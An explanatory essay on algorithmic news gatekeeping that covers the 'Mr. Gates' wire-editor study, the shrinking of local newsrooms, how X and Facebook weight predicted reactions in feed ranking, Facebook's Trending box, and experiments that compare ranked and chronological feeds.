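# Algorithmic gatekeeping of news and the responsibility for verifying it

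## What editors did before publication, and where people now get news

Algorithmic gatekeeping is the selection and ordering of news by software, a job editors once did. Social networks, video sites and search engines depend on it because each holds far more material than any one person could look through. The companies that run them, called platforms, distribute material made mostly by other people. A news publisher, such as a newspaper or a broadcaster, produces news under its own name and is responsible for it. For most of the twentieth century, the organisation that selected the news also checked it and took the blame when it was wrong. Software now selects much of the news, usually without checking it, and people disagree about whether publishers, platforms, outside fact-checkers or readers should check it instead.

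### Three jobs in one building

Gatekeeping means deciding which reports reach the public and how prominently. A newspaper editor can put a report at the top of page one, give it a paragraph on page fourteen, or leave it out. Verification means establishing whether a report is true by checking sources, documents and witnesses. A reporter who hears of a death from the police also calls the hospital or the family, an editor asks how the reporter knows, and a lawyer may read the story before publication if it accuses somebody. News organisations also answer for their errors after publication. They issue corrections, and people can complain to the editor or, in some countries, to a press council or a broadcasting regulator. People whose reputation a false story has harmed can sue for libel.

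Libel law gave publishers a strong reason to check what they printed. Under the common law, a paper that repeats somebody else's defamatory claim is generally liable as if it had made the claim itself, so quoting the claim accurately is a poor defence. American law has been easier on the press since 1964, when the Supreme Court held in *New York Times v. Sullivan* that a public official must prove that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Even the strictest libel law covers only statements that damage an identifiable person or organisation. An invented report about a vaccine or a battle usually defames nobody, and the paper that prints it risks a complaint, a correction and some embarrassment.

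Editorial responsibility combines control over the selection and arrangement of news with a duty to answer for the result. Combining them is practical because whoever can keep a story out has also had the chance to check it. But one organisation doesn't have to choose and arrange the news, check it, and answer for it. Even in the best years of print, many small dailies took their national and foreign news from press agencies, and most of the checking was done before the copy reached them. The best-known study of gatekeeping examined a desk at a paper of this kind.

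### Mr. Gates and the wire

The word "gatekeeper" comes from Kurt Lewin, a social psychologist who studied how food gets from the shop or garden to the family table during the Second World War. He used it for the person, usually the housewife, who decided what to buy and serve. In his last article he applied the idea to news, which also travels through gated channels. He argued that either impartial rules govern a gate or a person or group has the power to decide between "in" and "out", and that the researcher's first task is to find out who that is.

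White (1964) took up Lewin's idea in *The "Gatekeeper"*, a case study first published in 1950, which describes a week in the work of a wire editor he called "Mr. Gates". Mr. Gates was in his mid-forties, had about 25 years' experience in journalism, and worked for a morning paper with a circulation of about 30,000 in an industrial Midwestern city. Three press associations sent him copy by wire. From it he chose the national and international stories for the front page and for the inside pages where those stories continued. From 6 to 13 February 1949, he kept every dispatch he turned down. At one in the morning, after the pages were finished, he wrote on each rejected dispatch why he had turned it down, if he could remember. This took him up to two hours a night.

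The paper received about 12,000 column inches over the week and printed 1,297, roughly a tenth. Many of Mr. Gates's notes on the rejected stories were blunt. He wrote "he's too Red" on one dispatch, "don't care for suicides" on another, and "never use this" on a story about the Townsend Plan, an old-age pension scheme he thought little of. Asked afterwards about his prejudices, he listed President Truman's economics, daylight saving time, warm beer and "a publicity-seeking minority with headquarters in Rome", which he said he did not help a lot.

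White concluded that the selection of news is highly subjective and based on the gatekeeper's own experiences, attitudes and expectations. His own counts support this only in part. Of some 1,330 reasons that Mr. Gates noted for rejecting stories, 423 were that a story was dull, trivial, propaganda or otherwise unworthy. About 640, nearly half, were a lack of space, and in another 172 cases he was waiting for a later version or more information. Timing also mattered, since a dispatch with a good chance of making the front page at half past seven might not be worth the remaining space at eleven. Rejecting a story for lack of space is also a judgment, because he had given the space to something he liked better. Still, the size of the page and the time of night kept out many stories, and a different editor would have faced the same limits. The study also covers only one man in one week, and it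 relies on the reasons he was willing to write down hours later.

Hardly any of the notes concern truth. Mr. Gates marked 18 pieces "B. S." and 16 "propaganda", and some of those may have been judgments about accuracy, but none of the reasons White listed was that Mr. Gates had tried to confirm a story and failed. The big foreign story that week was the trial of Cardinal Mindszenty in Hungary. An American cardinal, Samuel Stritch, complained publicly that the news agencies were not giving the sources of their daily reports on it. All three agencies sent out the complaint, and Mr. Gates rejected it each time, twice as propaganda. The complaint was about how the agencies knew what they were reporting, and the paper's readers never saw it.

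Other wire editors seem to have been no more inquisitive. Walter Gieber studied the telegraph editors of 16 Wisconsin dailies in 1956 and found them passive; by White's account, they did not examine the incoming news in a truly critical way. Gieber found the same thing when he repeated the study in Indiana. So even then, editors at many papers trusted others to check the news rather than carefully checking every item locally.

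### Other faults of the old arrangement

An editor's personal taste was only one source of bias. *The Roots of a Sociology of News* (Reese and Ballinger, 2001) discusses White's study alongside Warren Breed's 1955 study of how news organisations train reporters to follow house policy. Mr. Gates had absorbed some of his paper's policy, and said he liked stories "slanted to conform to our editorial policies". A group that both the editor and the publisher disliked had few ways into the paper, and in a town with one daily it had few other ways to reach the public.

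Editors also faced financial pressure, because a small paper may depend for income on the people it reports on, as the *Aurelia Star* in Iowa seems to have done. It shut down in February 2025 after the county board voted not to place public notices in it, according to Metzger (2025) in *The State of Local News 2025*, the yearly count of American local news outlets by Northwestern University's Medill journalism school. An editor in that position has a reason to go easy on the board, though there is no sign that the *Star* ever did.

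News that editors had checked could still be badly wrong. In May 2004, more than a year after the invasion of Iraq, the editors of the *New York Times* told readers that some of the paper's reporting on Iraqi weapons had not been rigorous enough. The stories had gone through one of the best-staffed newsrooms in the world. Under the old arrangement, though, readers could hold a news organisation to account, and it had to respond in its own name, even if the *Times* did so late.

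### The move to platforms

Platforms have given much of Mr. Gates's job to recommender systems, software that selects and orders items for each user. These systems usually work by predicting engagement, meaning measurable reactions such as clicks, comments, shares and viewing time. While Mr. Gates made one front page for 30,000 families, a recommender system makes a separate one for every user and can remake it each time that user opens the app.

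The best regular measure of how many people get news from social media and video networks is a yearly survey by the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford. In its *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026), which averages 48 countries and territories, 54% of respondents said they got news from these networks in a given week. This was the first time the networks had led both television (52%) and publishers' own websites and apps (51%). The networks were the main source of news for 30% of respondents, up from 22% five years earlier, and 12% got news from nowhere else, double the share in 2020.

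The networks now lead because the older sources have fallen further since 2021. That year, as Press Gazette (2026) pointed out, the networks stood at 56%, two points higher than now, while television was at 64% and publishers' sites at 63%. The Reuters Institute calls the change a drift rather than a shift, which seems right for the headline number but not for the rise in people who rely mainly or wholly on the networks. That rise matters more to the question of who checks the news, because these people have the least chance of seeing an editor's selection elsewhere.

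The averages also combine widely differing groups. In Germany, 18% of respondents name social media and video networks as their main source of news, compared with 48% in Indonesia. Publishers' sites still lead the networks in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and several European countries. Age matters at least as much as geography. Among people aged 18 to 24, 52% say they get their news mainly through these networks or AI assistants. The assistants answer questions in newly written text, and 10% of all respondents now use them for news each week.

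Most users of Facebook, Instagram and TikTok say they generally see news there only when they are on the platform for other reasons. That gives the ranking more influence over them than a front page had over someone who bought a paper to read it. The companies' decisions also affect the figures. Meta, which owns Facebook, said in 2025 that it would increase the amount of news on Facebook, and the Reuters Institute thinks this probably raised the 2026 numbers.

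The survey sampled 97,520 people, about 2,000 in each market. The margin of sampling error is roughly two percentage points either way for a single country and much smaller for the average, so chance is unlikely to explain a three-point lead. Other problems are harder to quantify. People without internet access cannot answer an online questionnaire, so the survey overstates the use of online sources, most of all in countries where many people are offline. Averaging by market gives Denmark as much weight as the United States. Respondents may misremember where they saw a story, and the survey counts a glance at one headline in a week as use, just as it does two hours a night.

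The categories also record how news reached people but not who produced it. Someone who watches a BBC report on YouTube is using a video network and also watching professionally checked news. The 54% therefore does not measure how much unchecked material people see. The survey's strength is that it uses similar questions every year, and the trend in the answers is hard to explain as an artefact of the method.

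Only 37% of respondents said they trust most news most of the time, the lowest figure since the Reuters Institute began measuring in 2015, and just 22% trust news on social media. 62% said they worry about telling what is real from what is fake online, up four points in a year. Overall trust has probably fallen partly because people get more of their news from places they trust less, even though their trust in the big individual news brands has held up fairly well. These figures don't measure accuracy, since people can distrust a true report and believe a false one, and being suspicious of everything is no substitute for checking. Oddly, many people have moved towards the sources they trust least, which the institute attributes to convenience.

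### Fewer people to do the checking

The move to platforms would matter less if the newsrooms behind the feed were in good health. In the United States, where the counts are most detailed, they are not. A story that Fortune (2025) carried on Medill's 2025 report put newspaper jobs at 365,460 in 2005 and 91,550 two decades later, a fall of three-quarters. That is the whole industry, advertising staff and press operators included, so it overstates what is known about reporters alone. Metzger found, however, that newspaper jobs fell by 7% in the latest year and that the number of journalists across all media shrank at a similar rate. (The Fortune story also gave the number of American newspapers as 4,490. Metzger counted more than 5,400, and the lower number is close to his figure for papers that are not dailies. It is the kind of slip a copy desk exists to catch.)

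Later figures also show a decline. *The lost newspaper jobs of 2025*, a newsletter by a former employee of the *Washington Post*, put that year's loss at 8%, before the *Post* laid off more than 300 journalists. Rebuild Local News' *New Local Journalist Index Reveals 2026 Data on Local News Crisis* (2026) estimates that there is the equivalent of 7.8 local journalists for every 100,000 residents, down from about 40 in 2002. Rebuild Local News campaigns for public support of local news, and its partner in the index sells software to public relations firms. The two have also changed their method, so the small drop from last year's 8.2 means little, but the fall of four-fifths since 2002 is too large to be explained by method alone. They also found that crime takes up a larger share of local coverage where reporters are scarcest, so having fewer reporters changes which news is covered as well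 as how much.

Closures have sped up. Between July 2025 and August 2026, 170 American newspapers shut, nearly three a week, according to the Medill Local News Initiative's *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026). About 5,400 remain, 40% fewer than in 2004. The Initiative's *Inside the 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026) counts 238 news deserts, which are counties with no source of professional, locally based news. That is 26 more than a year before, the largest yearly rise in at least five years. Traffic to local newspapers' websites has also dropped 50%, according to Editor and Publisher's *Medill releases 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026).

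Seventy-five new outlets opened in the past year, but new outlets tend to open outside the areas that lack local news. In the 2025 count, more than 90% of digital-only local news sites were in metropolitan counties, while almost 80% of news deserts were in mainly rural ones. The *Southern Illinoisan*, a surviving regional paper, has three news reporters for an area the size of Massachusetts and New Jersey combined. When a post about a county board in that area starts to spread, there may be nobody within an hour's drive whose job is to check whether it is true.

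Platforms now select the news for a large and growing part of the public, but they did not automatically take on the job of verifying it. A feed may show a newspaper story that was checked before publication below a post whose author checked nothing. Who should check that post is an open question, and the answer depends partly on what placed it above the story.

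## How a recommender system chooses which news to show

A post appears above a newspaper story in a user's feed because ranking software gave it a higher score for that user. The score is mostly a prediction of how the user will react to the post, such as by liking it, arguing with it or sending it to a friend. Companies count different reactions and weight them differently, but the big feeds work in much the same way. The software gathers items the user could see, predicts the user's reactions to each, combines the predictions into one score, and removes or moves some items before showing the feed.

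### From thousands of posts to one screen

X, formerly Twitter, has published more of its ranking code than any other large social network. In the notes to its May release, X (2026) describes two sources of candidate posts for "For You", the feed users see by default. Thunder supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows, and Phoenix searches the rest of the network. Phoenix represents the user's past behaviour as one list of numbers and each post as another. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the results and keeps the posts with the highest totals. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and anything from accounts the user has blocked or muted.

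The remaining posts go to a transformer, the kind of neural network also used in chatbots. For each post, it estimates the probability that the user will like it, reply, repost it, linger over it, mute the author or report it, among other reactions. X's engineers have removed the hand-written features that used to guide these estimates, so anything the model learns about a news agency or an anonymous account comes from how people reacted to them before. The model scores each post independently of the other candidates, which lets X reuse the scores but also means that a rumour gets the same score whether or not the same batch contains a correction.

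JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the August version of the code, traces a request through to the feed. The software scores a few thousand candidate posts and selects 50, of which 35 reach the feed. The other 15 are spares, because safety checks after the ranking remove some posts. Before the selection, the software multiplies the score of any post from an account the user doesn't follow by 0.75. It also lowers the scores of repeated posts by one author, so that the second keeps 62.5% of its score, the third 43.75%, and so on towards a floor of 25%. This stops one account from filling the feed, but it puts newspapers at a disadvantage, because a newspaper may post dozens of stories a day that then compete with each other.

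Meta describes a similar process for posts from a Facebook user's friends, Pages and groups. The system gathers all the new posts, leaves out those Meta has flagged for breaking its rules, and uses thousands of signals to predict which ones the user will find most interesting.

Recommender systems also differ in the evidence behind their predictions. *Incorporation of Journalistic Approaches Into Algorithm Design* (Bastian, Trilling and Makhortykh, 2026) sorts news recommenders into four groups. Popularity-based systems, like the "most read" box on a news site, show everyone the same list. They need no personal data, but anyone who can generate fake clicks can manipulate them. Collaborative filtering recommends what people with similar habits have read. If readers who followed the same murder trial as you went on to read about a hospital closure, the system recommends that story to you too.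 Content-based filtering ("semantic" in the paper's terms) compares the articles themselves, so a reader of one trial report gets more trial reports. These can add to the reader's knowledge of the subject or just repeat it. Hybrid systems combine these methods, and the large social feeds are best described as hybrids. A false story can rank highly under any of the four, since it can be popular, appeal to people with similar habits and closely resemble a true one.

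### The formula and a worked example

X's notes give the step that combines the predictions as a weighted sum:

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability of each reaction)

The model produces the probabilities, and people at the company choose the weights. In an invented example, a platform gives a like a weight of 1, a share 5 and a comment 15, and has to rank two posts about a local hospital for the top of one user's feed. One is a newspaper report that a journalist has checked with the hospital, and the other is a false rumour that the emergency ward is about to close.

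| | Checked report | False rumour |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a like (weight 1) | 0.05, adds 0.05 | 0.04, adds 0.04 |
| Probability of a share (weight 5) | 0.01, adds 0.05 | 0.03, adds 0.15 |
| Probability of a comment (weight 15) | 0.01, adds 0.15 | 0.03, adds 0.45 |
| **Score** | **0.25** | **0.64** |
| Source-quality factor | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| **Score after the factor** | **0.225** | **0.192** |

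The user is slightly more likely to like the report but three times as likely to share or comment on the rumour, so the rumour scores much higher. A predicted comment adds the same amount to the score whether it would be a frightened question or a complaint that the story is untrue. With these probabilities, changing the weights puts the report first only if the weights for shares and comments add up to less than half the weight of a like, at which point the platform is hardly counting shares and comments.

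Multiplying each score by a rating of the source reverses the order, but only narrowly. If the rumour's source had a rating of 0.4 instead of 0.3, the rumour would score 0.256 and stay on top. Because the rating applies to the source and not the story, a newspaper's mistakes get the same rating as its best reporting, and an accurate post from an unknown witness gets marked down. Somebody also has to decide the ratings, which brings back some of the editorial judgment that the formula left out.

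Truth affects the ranking directly only if someone adds a term for it to the score. It can also affect the ranking indirectly, because users who recognise the rumour as false may be more likely to hide or report it, and most platforms lower the score for that. The rumour then drops in those users' feeds but stays high for people the model predicts will believe it, who most need a correction. Measuring how often any of this happens requires experiments on real feeds rather than invented numbers.

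### Facebook's points for "meaningful" interactions

Facebook's best-documented weights date from January 2018, when the company began ranking posts for what it called meaningful social interactions. According to internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed in 2021, a like counted for one point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare for five, and a substantial comment for thirty. Facebook valued reactions more than likes because it took them as a sign that a post had made a greater emotional impression, according to Nieman Lab (2021). The angry face counted as much as the other reactions.

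The company chose these numbers quickly. An internal note from December 2017 raised the question of how it could use "rigorous research and science" to set the weights in little more than a month, according to a CNN Business story carried by KEYT. A Facebook spokeswoman responded that the change followed a significant amount of research and tests of several versions, and that likes, comments and shares had counted before. Both accounts may be right, because research can support the idea that conversations should count for more than likes without settling whether a comment should count as fifteen likes or thirty.

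A comment earned its points even if it attacked the post. The Wall Street Journal (2021) described a BuzzFeed list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying, which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. In many of the comments, people criticised BuzzFeed for publishing the list or argued with one another about race. Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, said the company's news videos had trouble reaching a wide audience at the time.

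Facebook later changed the points, and in September 2020 it cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero. Newser's *Facebook Tweaked Its News Feed, Saw 'Unhealthy Side Effects'*, a summary of the Journal's reporting, attributes the company's slowness on some other fixes to Mark Zuckerberg's worry that people would engage less with Facebook. Meta does not publish its current weights, so the 2018 figures are evidence of how the company once made such choices but a poor guide to today's feed.

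### The weights X has published

Twitter first released ranking code in 2023. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University noted at the time that the formula gave a high weight to negative feedback, and that Twitter had already changed the weights file once since then. Later versions of the code omitted the working weights until the release of 13 August 2026. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times more than a like"), gives the fullest list from that release. A repost had a weight of 1, a reply or a quote 5, and a click on an outside link 0.2.

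X has kept adjusting the numbers. Mick, a user who goes through every version with an AI model, covers the newest release, from early December 2026, in his thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*. Nobody seems to have confirmed his reading, so the December column below is less certain than the August one, which several people worked out separately.

| Predicted reaction | August 2026 (Antipov) | December 2026 (Mick) |
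|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Follow the author | 4 | 4 |
| Send by private message | 5 | 5 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 20 |
| Choose "not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Block the author | −31.2 | −31.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 | −234 |

The penalty for "not interested" went up four times between August and December, twice by exactly 10% and most recently by about 5%. People take round steps like these when they are trying out a setting.

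X's weights multiply the probability that a particular viewer will do something, such as like or report a post, not the number of people who have already done it. After the August release, people began to say that one report cancelled 468 likes, which is the report weight of 234 divided by the like weight of 0.5. X's developers added a note the next day to correct this. Antipov explains that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a huge weight to matter. If a user has a 5% chance of liking a post, the typical chance of a report is below 0.005%. The chance of a report then takes less than 0.012 off the score, while the chance of a like adds 0.025.

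According to X, when a user reports a post, the report mainly affects what people with similar habits see, and only if the post had appeared in the user's own feed. This makes it harder for a coordinated group to bury an accurate story. It also means that well-informed users who report a false story do little to keep it from people with different habits.

The likelihood that a person will open a news article adds little to a post's score on X. In the August version, a predicted click on an outside link had less than half the weight of a predicted like and a twenty-fifth of the weight of a predicted reply. Some of that gap makes up for how rare replies are, so it does not mean that X values a reply 25 times as much as a read. With reposts counted as shares and replies as comments, the hospital rumour would again score higher under these weights, at 0.20 compared with 0.085 for the checked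 report.

JOPR counts about sixty predictions in the August code. The weights X has published are for what users do, and none is for accuracy. The closest thing to an accuracy weight is a separate set of safety labels, one of which can confine a post that breaches X's civic integrity rules to its author's own page.

X's vice-president of product, Keith Coleman, told TechCrunch that people would be "fairly shocked" by how much the company was releasing, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), researchers had objected that the earlier version, from January, lacked what they needed to understand how X works. The August weights met part of that complaint. A harder problem is that much of the selection now happens inside a neural network. Gregor Wiedemann pointed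 out in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* that older code openly revealed a preference for Elon Musk's posts. Anyone could find such a preference by reading the code, but finding one that a model has learned takes extensive testing. Outsiders also cannot confirm that X runs exactly what it publishes.

### What Google says about quality

Google talks more about quality than the social networks do, but it doesn't publish how much each ranking factor counts. It says it orders stories in Google News partly by relevance, prominence, authoritativeness, freshness, location and language. In Discover, the article feed in its phone app, it matches items to each user's interests. Google warns publishers against misleading previews and playing on outrage or morbid curiosity, and it asks news sites for clear dates, bylines and information about who publishes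 them.

Google sums up its standard as experience, expertise, authoritativeness and trust. It says its systems look for a mix of signals that tend to accompany these qualities, but that the standard is not itself a ranking factor. Google also pays thousands of people to rate search results by this standard. Their ratings help Google judge changes to the system but do not directly affect the ranking of the pages they rate.

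This resembles the source-quality factor in the worked example, though Google has never said how large such a factor would be. The signals are reasonable, because a site that names its reporters and that other sites link to probably checks its stories more than one that hides who runs it. But software can measure all of these signals without checking whether a given story is true. The *New York Times* reports on Iraqi weapons would have scored very well on every signal.

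### Facebook Trending, 2014–2018

For two and a half years, Facebook had journalists review part of what its software selected. They worked on Trending, a small box beside the main feed that launched in January 2014 and listed subjects people were discussing. Software identified subjects getting unusual attention, and a team in New York, mostly young journalists on contract, decided which ones to publish. These curators wrote a headline and a short summary for each subject and chose an article to go with it. Under their guidelines, they were to look for the subject in established news outlets, which was a quick but rough way to check whether the event had happened.

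On 9 May 2016 the technology site Gizmodo reported a claim by a former Facebook news curator, an anonymous conservative, that colleagues had kept out subjects popular with conservative readers, including Mitt Romney and the CPAC conference. Former curators also said that managers had told them to "inject" stories the software had not picked. Others on the team denied deliberately suppressing anything, and Gizmodo could not establish whether left-wing subjects had been treated any better. The next day John Thune, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to demand an explanation.

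Facebook replied on 23 May that its investigation had found no systematic bias and that the curators had approved liberal and conservative subjects at virtually identical rates, but that it could not exclude isolated misconduct or unintended bias. It also promised to stop using its lists of news outlets to judge how important a subject was. Those lists were an obvious target for a charge of bias because somebody had chosen the outlets, but the curators also used them to check stories.

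On 26 August, Facebook removed the written summaries from Trending and dismissed the curators, who numbered 15 to 18 according to Quartz. The remaining staff still had to confirm that each topic related to a real event. Within three days, Trending was promoting a false report from a site named Ending the Fed that Fox News had fired its presenter Megyn Kelly as a "traitor" for backing Hillary Clinton. Kelly still worked there, which staff could have confirmed by checking Fox's own pages. Facebook removed the story after some hours and apologised, explaining that the topic had qualified because there were enough articles and posts about it.

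The *Washington Post* then recorded the Trending box every hour on working days for about three weeks, and found five plainly false stories and three badly inaccurate ones. The *Post* had made no such count while the curators were at work, so nobody knows how many false stories the curators had let through. In January 2017 Facebook began to pick subjects by how many publishers were covering them, which restored a weak form of the old test. Facebook closed Trending in June 2018 and said it had accounted for less than 1.5% of clicks to news publishers.

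Facebook removed its curators in response to the complaint about which stories they selected. The curators had also checked the stories, so most of the checking ended too.

### How journalists adapt to ranking

Journalists can see within minutes how a post is doing, and they change what they produce in response. Fortune (2018) harshly criticised publishers that had devoted heavy resources to chasing views on Facebook, which took most of the revenue and controlled the relationship with advertisers. Many newsrooms moved staff from writing to video in those years because Facebook was favouring video. In September 2016 the company admitted that for two years it had overstated the average viewing time of videos by leaving out views shorter than three seconds.

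The 2018 change pushed publishers in another direction. Peretti complained to Facebook that what now spread was "fad/junky science", gross pictures and extremely disturbing news, and that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content", Newser reports. BuzzFeed had built its business on Facebook traffic and had its own reasons to object, but Peretti is more believable because he was complaining about material that was doing well for his company. Political parties in the European Union, Taiwan and India similarly told Facebook's researchers that the change had forced them to "skew negative". Their complaints are weaker evidence because parties have an interest in blaming someone else for their attacks on opponents.

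Advice on what to post now follows each release of code. Four days after X published its weights, Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, reported to social media managers that a copied link is worth 40 likes. Platforms then try to counter the tactics that such advice encourages. In 2014, Facebook started demoting clickbait headlines, which withhold the main fact to make people click. X labels posts that fish for replies and says it does not count predicted replies when it ranks them. Mick could not confirm that this rule is in force, because one of the switches for it is missing from the public code.

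According to Antipov, X also drops posts from the feed after 48 hours, though JOPR found that the limit varies with where a post comes from. Newsrooms therefore have to keep posting to stay in the feed. A reporter who spends a day confirming a story before posting it still gets the full 48 hours, but a rumour posted at once will already have been in the feed for a day. Publishers put much the same articles on their own sites, so people who never open the app also read what journalists wrote to suit the ranking.

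### Editors chased audiences too

A sceptical reader might say that none of this is new. The *New York Sun* sold papers in 1835 with invented reports of life on the moon, and the New York papers of the 1890s competed for readers with crime and war scares. Mr. Gates rejected hundreds of dispatches as dull or otherwise unworthy. News sites run "most read" boxes, and some use recommender systems. Bastian and colleagues argue that whoever designs such a system has to decide what to optimise it for, whether better-informed citizens or clicks that may lead to subscriptions. A newspaper can choose clicks as easily as a platform can.

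Editors and platforms both want attention, but they differ more in the material they choose from. Mr. Gates picked from agency copy, so even a story he chose purely to please his readers was one that somebody was supposed to have checked. X picks from whatever its users have posted in the past day or two. An editor can also turn down an unconfirmed story, even if it would sell. Plenty of editors have failed to do so, but a weighted sum of reactions doesn't take confirmation into account at all unless somebody adds it to the formula.

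Personal ranking also changes who sees a falsehood. A newspaper that printed one showed it to all its readers, including those who knew better and could write in to complain. A feed can show the hospital rumour mostly to people who are likely to believe it, and the hospital's own staff may never see it. Sorting every feed by date would remove the ranking weights, but the rumour would still appear without anyone having checked it with the hospital.

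## Measured effects of algorithmic ranking on the news people see

In an experiment in the autumn of 2020, Facebook sorted thousands of people's feeds by date, which increased how much they saw from untrustworthy sources but did not measurably change their political opinions. Researchers who study ranking look at three outcomes that can change independently: how much professional news people see, how much they see from unreliable sources, and what they believe. In public debates about feeds, people often treat a finding about one of these outcomes as proof about the others.

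### Facebook in date order

Andrew Guess and colleagues ran an experiment with Meta from 24 September to 23 December 2020, around the American presidential election. More than 20,000 consenting users took part on Facebook and a similar number on Instagram. The researchers left some users on the ranked feed and gave the others a feed that showed the newest posts first.

According to Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023), the share of content from untrustworthy sources on Facebook was more than two-thirds higher in the chronological feed than in the ranked one. The chronological feed reduced uncivil content by almost half. People also saw less from sources that shared their politics (48.1% of the feed, compared with 53.7% under ranking) and slightly less from the other side, because moderate and mixed sources made up more of the feed. The evidence for Instagram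 is less clear. According to the abstract of the study behind these figures, which George Washington University's IDDP carries in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), untrustworthy content rose on both platforms, but Iyer reports that the change on Instagram was not statistically significant.

People with the chronological feed also spent about a fifth less time on the platforms. Annenberg School for Communication's *First Findings from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Election Study Released* reports that they averaged 37% more time each day than the typical American user, compared with 73% more for participants with the ranked feed. If people on Facebook scrolled at the same speed as before, they still saw roughly a third more untrustworthy material in total, because its share of the feed grew by more than their use fell.

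The most likely explanation is that Facebook's ranking did more than predict engagement. By 2020 Meta was also demoting posts that its fact-checking partners had rated false, and pages that repeatedly published such posts. Sorting by date removed those penalties along with the engagement weights, and it also favors anyone who posts often. Guess and colleagues therefore compared date order with one company's ranking, penalties included, and a platform without such penalties might produce the opposite result.

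### The emergency measures

Meta changed the ranked feed while Guess and colleagues were running their experiment. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the company had made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to hold back false claims of voter fraud, and that Guess and colleagues had not reported the changes. The comparison group was therefore using a version of Facebook with less misinformation than usual for part of the study.

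To see how much Meta's emergency measures mattered, Bagchi and colleagues used a different Meta dataset, which counted views of links to more than a thousand news sites over the year around the experiment. Untrustworthy sites' share of those views was about 24% lower from 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021 than at other times. Bagchi and colleagues concluded that the measures might account for a considerable part of the difference Guess and colleagues had found.

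A rough calculation suggests that a difference would remain. Guess and colleagues found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, or about 59 such posts for every 100 in the chronological feed. Undoing a cut of 24% would raise the 59 to about 78, still about a fifth below the chronological feed. This probably corrects too much, because the period with the lower share covers only a little over half of the experiment. On the other hand, Bagchi and colleagues note that a surge of false claims about the election may have hidden some of the measures' effect. The two teams' percentages also can't be combined exactly, because they defined "untrustworthy" differently. One used ratings of news sites, and the other counted anyone with two or more strikes for posting misinformation.

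*Science*, which published the experiment, said in an editorial that the emergency measures may have swayed the paper's conclusions, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. Some outside evidence supports the idea that the measures worked. Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025), in *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, cite an analysis of the web browsing of 1.3 million Americans, in which daily visits to low-quality publishers fell after the November changes, though monthly traffic to their sites hardly changed.

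The two teams disagree about what an ordinary Facebook feed would have looked like, but the evidence from both implies that a company can reduce people's exposure to unreliable sources by changing its ranking. Meta later withdrew the emergency measures. Bagchi and colleagues cite internal documents and interviews in which some employees said it did so for the sake of growth.

### News organisations on X

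Guess and colleagues' main results concern sources of doubtful quality. The best experiment on professional news was conducted on X. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) recruited American users through the polling company YouGov in July 2023 and randomly assigned them to the ranked "For you" feed or the chronological "Following" feed. They worked without X's cooperation and paid participants to stay on their assigned feed. After about seven weeks, 4,965 participants completed the final survey.

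Several hundred participants also installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts they would see under each setting. This let the researchers compare each person's two feeds.

| Posts from | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| News organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

After adjusting for differences between users, Gauthier and colleagues estimated that posts from news organisations fell by 58.1% in the ranked feed. Liberal outlets lost more posts in absolute terms because people followed more of them, but liberal and conservative outlets both lost a little over half of their share. The replacement posts were more popular, and the average post in the ranked feed had 13,212 likes, nearly five times the average in the chronological feed.

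Gauthier and colleagues describe this as the algorithm demoting traditional media, but a newspaper's share of the feed can also shrink without its posts being scored lower. The "For you" feed adds posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, which dilute everything else, including the newspapers the user chose. Date order also favors newspapers because they post all day. The 58% figure reliably measures the gap between the two settings X offered, and a user who switched from date order to "For you" lost more than half of the professional news at the top of the feed. The figure dates from 2023, and X has since rebuilt its ranking.

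The researchers measured a fall in the share of posts from organisations whose job includes checking facts. They sorted accounts by type and political leaning but did not check whether the posts were true. Newspapers will have made some errors, and some of the activists' posts will have been accurate.

### YouTube's news section in France

In *From institutional journalism to political extremes*, Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues (2026) used bots to audit the French version of YouTube's news section from 17 January to 10 April 2022, in the run-up to the first round of the presidential election. Each bot opened a browser with no viewing history, picked a video at random from the news section, watched for about five minutes, and then let autoplay choose four more. Over 12,000 sessions, the researchers collected 1.31 million recommendations and labelled the 1,000 most frequent sources by hand.

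At the first step, television channels, radio stations, newspapers and online news sites together had about 210,000 recommendations, while YouTube's own creators, including politicians with channels, had 51,000. By the fifth step, recommendations for the news outlets had fallen 28.6% to 150,000, and those for the creators had risen 27.5% to 65,000. Newspapers fared worst, dropping from 24,000 to 8,000. Television did better, perhaps because its material already suits a video site.

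Figeac and colleagues conclude that YouTube favours its own creators over established journalism from the outset. Their counts don't support that as stated, since news outlets received four times as many recommendations as creators at the first step and still more than twice as many at the fifth. A sounder finding is that the longer a bot followed YouTube's recommendations, the less news from professional outlets it was offered. After a creator's video, YouTube tended to recommend more videos by creators and seldom led the bot back to a newspaper or broadcaster.

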